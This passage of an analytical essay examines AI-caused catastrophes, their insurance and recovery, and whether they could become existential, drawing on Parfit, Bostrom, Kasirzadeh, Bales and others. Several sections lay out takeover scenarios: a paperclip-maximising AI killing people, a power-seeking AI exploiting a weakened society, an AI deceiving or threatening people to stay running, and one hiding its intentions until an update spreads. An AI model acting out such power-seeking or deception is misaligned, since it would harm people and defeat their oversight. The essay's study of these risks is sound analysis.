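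If all 1,000 companies depend on one AI model that fails in 1 per cent of years, the expected cost is still £10 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and £1 billion in a year when the model fails, so it needs 50 times as much capital. If investors want an extra 8 per cent a year for putting their money at risk, the capital costs £80 million a year instead of £1.6 million. Each company's own risk has not changed, but its premium rises from about £11,600 to £90,000, which is nine times its expected loss and more than most would pay.

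Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion in January 2026 for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. It applies to general liability policies, which cover claims by other people against the policyholder. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes two narrower versions. One excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, and the other applies to claims over a company's products and completed work. The insurer Berkley wrote the broadest exclusion, an "absolute" one that covers almost any use or development of AI, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans.

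These exclusions are optional, and in July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would use them. Companies may also still be covered by policies that weren't designed for AI. If an AI failure halts a logistics company's operations, the company's cyber or property insurance might pay for the lost business, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* points out that insurers often exclude a new risk broadly at first, then narrow the exclusion as they learn more. That may well happen with chatbots that defame people, because insurers will soon have thousands of claims to learn from. Experience will help much less with a failure that hits every customer at once, since the first one might bankrupt the insurer.

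A government can cover such losses more cheaply because it can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand. In the example, suppose insurers pay the first £100 million and the state pays the other £900 million. The insurers' capital then costs £8 million a year. If the state charges a fee equal to its expected cost of £9 million, the premium per company falls from £90,000 to £18,000.

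Governments already help insurers cover terrorism. Britain set up Pool Re, a reinsurer backed by the Treasury, in 1993, and the United States has shared insurers' terrorism losses since 2002. The American scheme pays only if officials certify an act of terrorism, so it would not cover a botched update and probably would not cover an AI agent acting alone. In 2022, the US Treasury began studying a similar scheme for catastrophic cyberattacks. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against losses too large for private insurers. The scheme would be compulsory, with fees based on risk estimates from experts and the developers.

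Companies may take more risks if taxpayers cover their losses. Fees based on each company's risk would help, but nobody has the claims data needed to calculate them. A government could instead require precautions it can check, such as staged updates, offline backups and an annual day of manual work. Without a scheme, it will probably end up supporting companies anyway, as Britain did when it guaranteed a loan after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and by then it is too late to require precautions.

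## How such a catastrophe differs from an existential one, and whether it could become one

Generators, backups and emergency loans help only if people survive a disaster and can rebuild. An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or cause a loss humanity could never repair. The disasters described so far are far less severe, but some researchers think one of them could lead to an existential catastrophe.

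### Permanence, learning and evidence

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity can recover from it, which can't be judged from the death toll alone. A pandemic that killed four billion people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt over the next three centuries. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would probably be existential, even if it killed far fewer people.

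The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes several forms of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Civilisation could collapse and never recover, or its technology could stop advancing far below the level it could have reached. Civilisation could also develop very advanced technology and waste it, for example by replacing people with machines that have no conscious experience.

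People can learn from a disaster they survive. The United States made its reliability rules for power grids mandatory after the 2003 blackout, and within months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to report nuclear accidents. Bostrom points out that trial and error is useless against a failure that leaves no opportunity to learn. Precautions against existential catastrophe have to work the first time. He adds that clumsy attempts to anticipate such catastrophes could backfire, because leaders could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies.

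There is also less direct evidence about existential risk. Researchers have some records of past blackouts and cyberattacks, though thin ones, but they can never have a record of human extinction, since anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether it was safe or lucky. Estimates of existential risk therefore rest on arguments, which may contain mistakes.

Bostrom argues that most of a supposedly tiny risk may come from errors in the analysis. For example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly flawed and the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Arguments that the risk is large can also be wrong.

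### A war that kills 99 per cent and a war that kills everyone

The best-known argument about how bad extinction would be comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the 99 per cent war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave 83 million. Parfit thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the second difference was very much greater.

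His reason was that nearly all of civilisation's possible history is still ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent future happiness, and others to agree mainly because it would prevent future achievements in science, art and justice.

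The comparison depends on whether the 83 million survivors could rebuild. If they had a 50 per cent chance of rebuilding, the 99 per cent war would destroy half of the expected value of the future, and the gap between the two wars would be half as large. If they had no chance, the two wars would be almost equally bad.

Bostrom quantifies the argument. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. He proposes a rule of thumb, called maxipok, to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe.

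Another philosopher, Toby Ord, made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He also gave reasons that do not require adding up future lives. For example, he argued that the present generation has no right to throw away the civilisation it inherited, and that humans may be the only beings capable of understanding the universe.

Accepting these arguments can reverse a government's priorities. Suppose it can fund only one of two projects. The first lowers the chance of a cyberattack that would kill 10 million people by one percentage point, saving 100,000 lives on average. The second lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the government counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today, the second project saves 83,000 lives on average, slightly fewer than the first. If it counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the second saves 100 billion on average, a million times as many as the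 first.

### Objections to putting extinction first

Nick Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* identifies two ethical questions that largely decide the matter. The first is whether it matters that people exist in the future at all. Someone who thinks morality is about helping people, not creating them, would choose the project against the cyberattack. The second is whether each additional period of human flourishing adds less value than the one before, in which case the millionth century may add very little.

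Another objection is that humanity may not last long anyway. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity will survive on average only about four more centuries, not the ten million that fit into a billion years. Saving the world this century then achieves much less, because something else will probably destroy it soon. Someone who thinks existential risk is very high therefore has less reason to consider reducing it overwhelmingly valuable, unless the risk will fall later. Bostrom thinks, perhaps rightly, that it would fall, because a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone once people lived on several, and because fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover.

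*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that the distant future matters enormously but rejects maxipok. It separates the value of an action into two parts:

change in value = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀).

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and 0 for not taking it. The first part of the formula is the benefit of a safer world, and the second is the benefit of a better one.

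In the paper's example, a powerful world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If the future is worth 100 without the government, introducing it changes that value by 0.01 × 100 − 5, or −4. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because the only criterion is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

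*Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that maxipok would work if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, but argues that many could fall in between. A permanent dictator, for instance, could build almost any kind of society. I find this persuasive. In the months after a huge but recoverable AI-caused disaster, frightened governments might create a lasting regime of this kind, and the disaster could then damage the distant future without counting as existential.

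### Sudden takeover or slow accumulation

Even someone who cares only about existential risk would have to worry about smaller disasters if these could become permanent. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) compares two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

In the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is sudden. The standard illustration is an AI far more intelligent than people that has been told to make as many paperclips as possible. It has access to factories, power grids and supply chains everywhere, and it uses each gain in power to acquire more. By the time people try to stop it, it is too strong, and it kills them to make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies.

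The "accumulative" hypothesis does not need such a powerful AI. It has five steps:

1. AI causes many separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unstable markets.
2. These harms make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are easier to deceive about a cyberattack.
3. Society gradually loses its resilience.
4. A shock arrives that a healthier society could have absorbed.
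5. Essential systems fail together, and civilisation never recovers.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed public trust, and criminals have hijacked huge networks of badly secured household devices. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

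The first four steps resemble smaller events that have already happened. The branching number also helps explain why gradual damage could be so dangerous. If a slow loss of spare capacity raised the branching number from 0.8 to 0.95, the same trigger would lead to an average of 20 failures instead of five.

The fifth step is much weaker. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. Tighter connections can explain how a collapse might reach every country at once, but not why nobody could ever rebuild. World output recovered quickly from COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence for fast disruption than for permanent damage.

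Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less likely than the decisive one. She may be right, but both could still be very unlikely. She supports the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario and general features of complex systems, and calls for computer simulations to test it.

### When several harms interact

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) gives a more detailed account of how AI-related harms could combine. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will be much worse together than separately, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, so his argument doesn't depend on the assumptions that sceptics of the paperclip story most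 often reject.

The second claim is the most convincing. Suppose a government can handle two crises a year properly. Each costs £10 billion if the government handles it and £50 billion if it doesn't. Two crises cost £20 billion, but four cost £120 billion, because the government can't handle the other two. Bales notes that COVID-19, at its worst, left Britain with little medical or administrative capacity for anything else.

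He describes other ways AI could weaken a society's ability to cope. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and guarded homes, and so have little reason to fix the problems everyone else faces. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

The third claim is that all this could become permanent, and Bales describes three main routes. A few people, companies or states could use AI to gain power that nobody can take back. Competition could force organisations to hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose control of society, even if no AI tried to seize it. Or an AI that seeks power could succeed because society is too weak and divided to resist. He compares this last route to the Spanish conquest of South America. On one explanation, South America was easier for the Spanish to conquer than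 North America because power there was more concentrated, so they could capture much of it in a single strike.

None of these routes requires civilisation to collapse. The way people recover from a disaster could make its effects permanent. Imagine that a government restores order after months of blackouts by letting AI systems run the power grid, the police and the distribution of food. Power returns, and most people are grateful. Twenty years later, nobody remembers how to run these services without AI, and any country that tried would fall behind its rivals.

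Bales concludes that the danger is plausible enough to study, but does not claim that any of this is likely. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as better defences against hackers. Permanence is again the hardest part to establish. Dictatorships have always depended on soldiers who might rebel and on rulers who grow old. AI might remove both weaknesses, but nobody knows whether such a regime could last for centuries.

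### Evidence for every link

A story with many plausible steps can seem more likely than it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step doesn't support the others. Proof that AI agents can break into a company doesn't show that they could cause a worldwide blackout. Even if they could, that wouldn't show that people could never restore the power.

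The table applies this test to a disaster that starts with a local failure:

| Link | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system fails, or someone misuses it | Many cases, including the attack on Hugging Face |
| The harm spreads through other systems | Many cases, but AI did not cause the largest ones |
| People fail to contain it | Blackouts and financial crises, though only for a limited time |
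| It threatens civilisation as a whole | No AI case |
| Recovery becomes impossible for ever | No case for humanity as a whole, from any cause |

The risk can also be higher than it looks because the links are not independent. Safeguards that seem separate can fail together if they rely on the same network or model, just as customers of the same supplier can.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of surviving it. In a simplified notation, their formula is

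existential risk = c(1 − Q) + g.

Here c is the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome. The last term, g, covers existential outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and irreversible loss of control. The paper does not estimate any of these. For illustration, if c is 10 per cent, Q is 95 per cent and g is 1 per cent, the existential risk is 1.5 per cent, and a third of it comes from catastrophes.

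The formula also helps to explain why preventing disasters and preventing existential catastrophe are different goals. In this example, recoverable catastrophes have a 9.5 per cent chance and permanent ones 0.5 per cent. A policy that only halved the chance of recoverable ones could save millions of lives, but the existential risk would still be 1.5 per cent. Q can fall even when the world becomes safer, as it would here, from 95 to about 90 per cent.

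Humanity avoids an existential outcome only if people survive, civilisation keeps or regains enough of its capacity, and people still have a meaningful say in their future. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that meeting one of these conditions does not make up for permanently failing another. They also warn that a slow recovery does not prove recovery is impossible, though it would have been easy to think so in several periods of history.

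### What past recoveries can tell us

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Governments, churches and universities continued to function, and surviving workers could demand higher wages because labor was scarce. But England's population did not return to its earlier level until the seventeenth century, partly because the plague kept coming back.

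The world wars killed a much smaller share of people. About 3 per cent of the world's population died in the Second World War, and Bostrom notes that both wars are barely visible on a graph of world population. Physical recovery was fast. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that bombed Japanese cities typically regained their former relative size within about 15 years. But Japan and western Europe had help from the United States, whose factories were intact. If a disaster hit every rich country at once, there might be nobody to send aid.

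Some societies have lost far more. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands and did not reach a million again until the 1930s. In both cases people survived, and other societies kept skills and books that later generations could learn from. After a worldwide collapse, survivors could not rely on other societies to preserve this knowledge, though far more books would remain.

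The European conquest of the Americas is the most worrying precedent. By many estimates, disease, war and forced labour killed around 90 per cent of the indigenous population in the century and a half after 1492. The survivors' descendants still live there, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned, because the conquerors stayed and took over the land and the government. Recovery can depend less on how many people survive than on whether someone prevents them from rebuilding.

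These cases can't show what would happen after a war like Parfit's, because no disaster in recorded history has killed half of the world's population. Medieval farmers also grew most of their own food, whereas a modern city could run short within days of losing power and transport. But modern survivors would understand germs, electricity and fertiliser, while medieval doctors did not know what caused the plague.

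Population size alone is probably not the main obstacle to recovery. Estimates of the smallest group that could survive in the long run range from a few hundred people to tens of thousands, far fewer than Parfit's 83 million survivors. Growing by only 0.1 per cent a year, the survivors would return to 8.3 billion in about 4,600 years, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of a billion years.

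Ord argues that rebuilding civilisation would probably be easier than building it the first time. Civilisations have arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would inherit crops, tools, books and cities full of refined metal. A common objection is that a second industrial revolution could be slower because people have already burned much of the easily mined coal that Britain relied on when it industrialised. But a good deal of coal remains near the surface, and survivors would already know how to generate electricity from rivers and wind.

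Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not happen. He suggests three possibilities: the disaster destroys some resource that people can't do without, human genes degenerate irreversibly, or people discover an easy way to cause immense destruction and can never forget it. Only the third has much to do with AI, and the fit is imperfect. A dangerous model is useless without computers, so the danger would return only after people had rebuilt the industry that makes them.

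Civilisation might then collapse again each time it reached that point. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could go on for ever. If each new civilisation had an 80 per cent chance of collapsing in the same way, the chance of ten collapses in a row would be about 11 per cent. Sooner or later one would escape the cycle or die out.

### An AI that keeps people from rebuilding

Most historical disasters ended, and the survivors could then recover. Comparisons with them would be much less reassuring if an AI continued to attack power stations, laboratories and governments.

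Suppose that people rebuild a share b of their missing capacity each year, while the AI destroys a share d of whatever is working. Capacity settles at the level where repairs and damage balance:

working share = b/(b + d).

If people rebuild 20 per cent of what is missing each year and nothing attacks them, they eventually recover completely. If the AI also destroys 20 per cent of what is standing each year, they level off at half of what they had before the disaster. If it destroys 80 per cent, they level off at a fifth. The size of the first disaster does not affect these long-run levels, so a modest disaster followed by endless sabotage would eventually leave people worse off than a terrible one followed by peace.

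This is why Stix and colleagues rate persistence separately from severity. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, whether that is a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. They expect economic and military competition to push society towards this state, and they recommend giving each AI system only the access and permissions that its task requires.

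To block recovery for good, an AI would need a reason to keep causing damage, such as a goal that human recovery threatened or an order from a person. A malfunction could repeat the same damage many times, but people would eventually work out how to avoid it. The AI would also have to detect rebuilding everywhere, including in places with few computers, and be able to stop it.

Above all, the AI would have to keep itself running. If a tenth of its remaining computers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, 12 per cent would be left after 20 years and about half a per cent after 50. A collapse severe enough to stop people from making things would probably also close the chip factories and power stations the AI depended on. To survive such a collapse, the AI would need robots that could run an industrial economy, or people who did the work because it had deceived, paid or threatened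 them.

No AI system is known to have come close to surviving without the companies that run it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can cause unexpected harm, but it stopped after the agents lost network access and does not show that they can survive without those companies. Doing so may become easier as companies automate more factories and repairs.

An AI could also gain lasting control without ruining the economy. It would have all the electricity and chips it needed, and people might live comfortably but have no real influence. This seems to me a more plausible route to a permanent disaster than a war against survivors in the ruins, because the AI would not have to destroy the industry that sustains it. It still requires an AI, or a group of them, that people can't overrule.

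### How one disaster could change the risk of the next

A disaster that humanity recovers from could still raise or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe later. It might lower the chance by frightening people into taking precautions. Bostrom thinks a major catastrophe could increase support for preventing existential risk, though he calls this the worst possible way to focus people's minds. Bales accepts that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could also reduce other harms from AI.

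This view rests mostly on analogies, such as the treaties that followed other warning shots. One of the better analogies is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The crisis had badly frightened both governments but left their institutions undamaged and able to negotiate. An AI disaster that disabled communications or brought down governments might leave institutions unable to do so.

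The pessimistic view is that a disaster would leave people less able to deal with the next one. Bales cites research on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters wear down a community's resilience. He adds that a weakened society would be more exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. He doubts that greater awareness of AI takeover would make up for this, but he offers no measurement to support that judgement.

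An AI disaster could also speed up the race to build more powerful systems. During the Second World War, scientists in the United States urged work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the American project continued and produced the first nuclear weapons. If a country blamed a rival's AI for a devastating cyberattack, it might likewise rush to build a more powerful system and skip the safety tests, even if the accusation later proved false.

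Whether a disaster makes people safer overall depends on how likely it is to lead to good precautions instead of a race. Nobody has good evidence for the numbers involved, but suppose the existential risk from AI over the next 50 years is 10 per cent, and that precautions would lower it to 5 per cent while a race would raise it to 20 per cent. A disaster would then reduce the risk only if the chance of its leading to precautions were more than two-thirds. If a race would raise the risk to only 15 per cent, that chance would need to be more than a half.

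The precautions would also have to address the right danger. If a botched update shut down hospitals, governments would probably require companies to release updates in stages. Staged releases would help prevent another such accident but would do little to stop an AI system that hid its intentions until the update had reached everyone. And if engineers had fixed the first disaster within two days by switching off the model, officials might conclude that this would always work.
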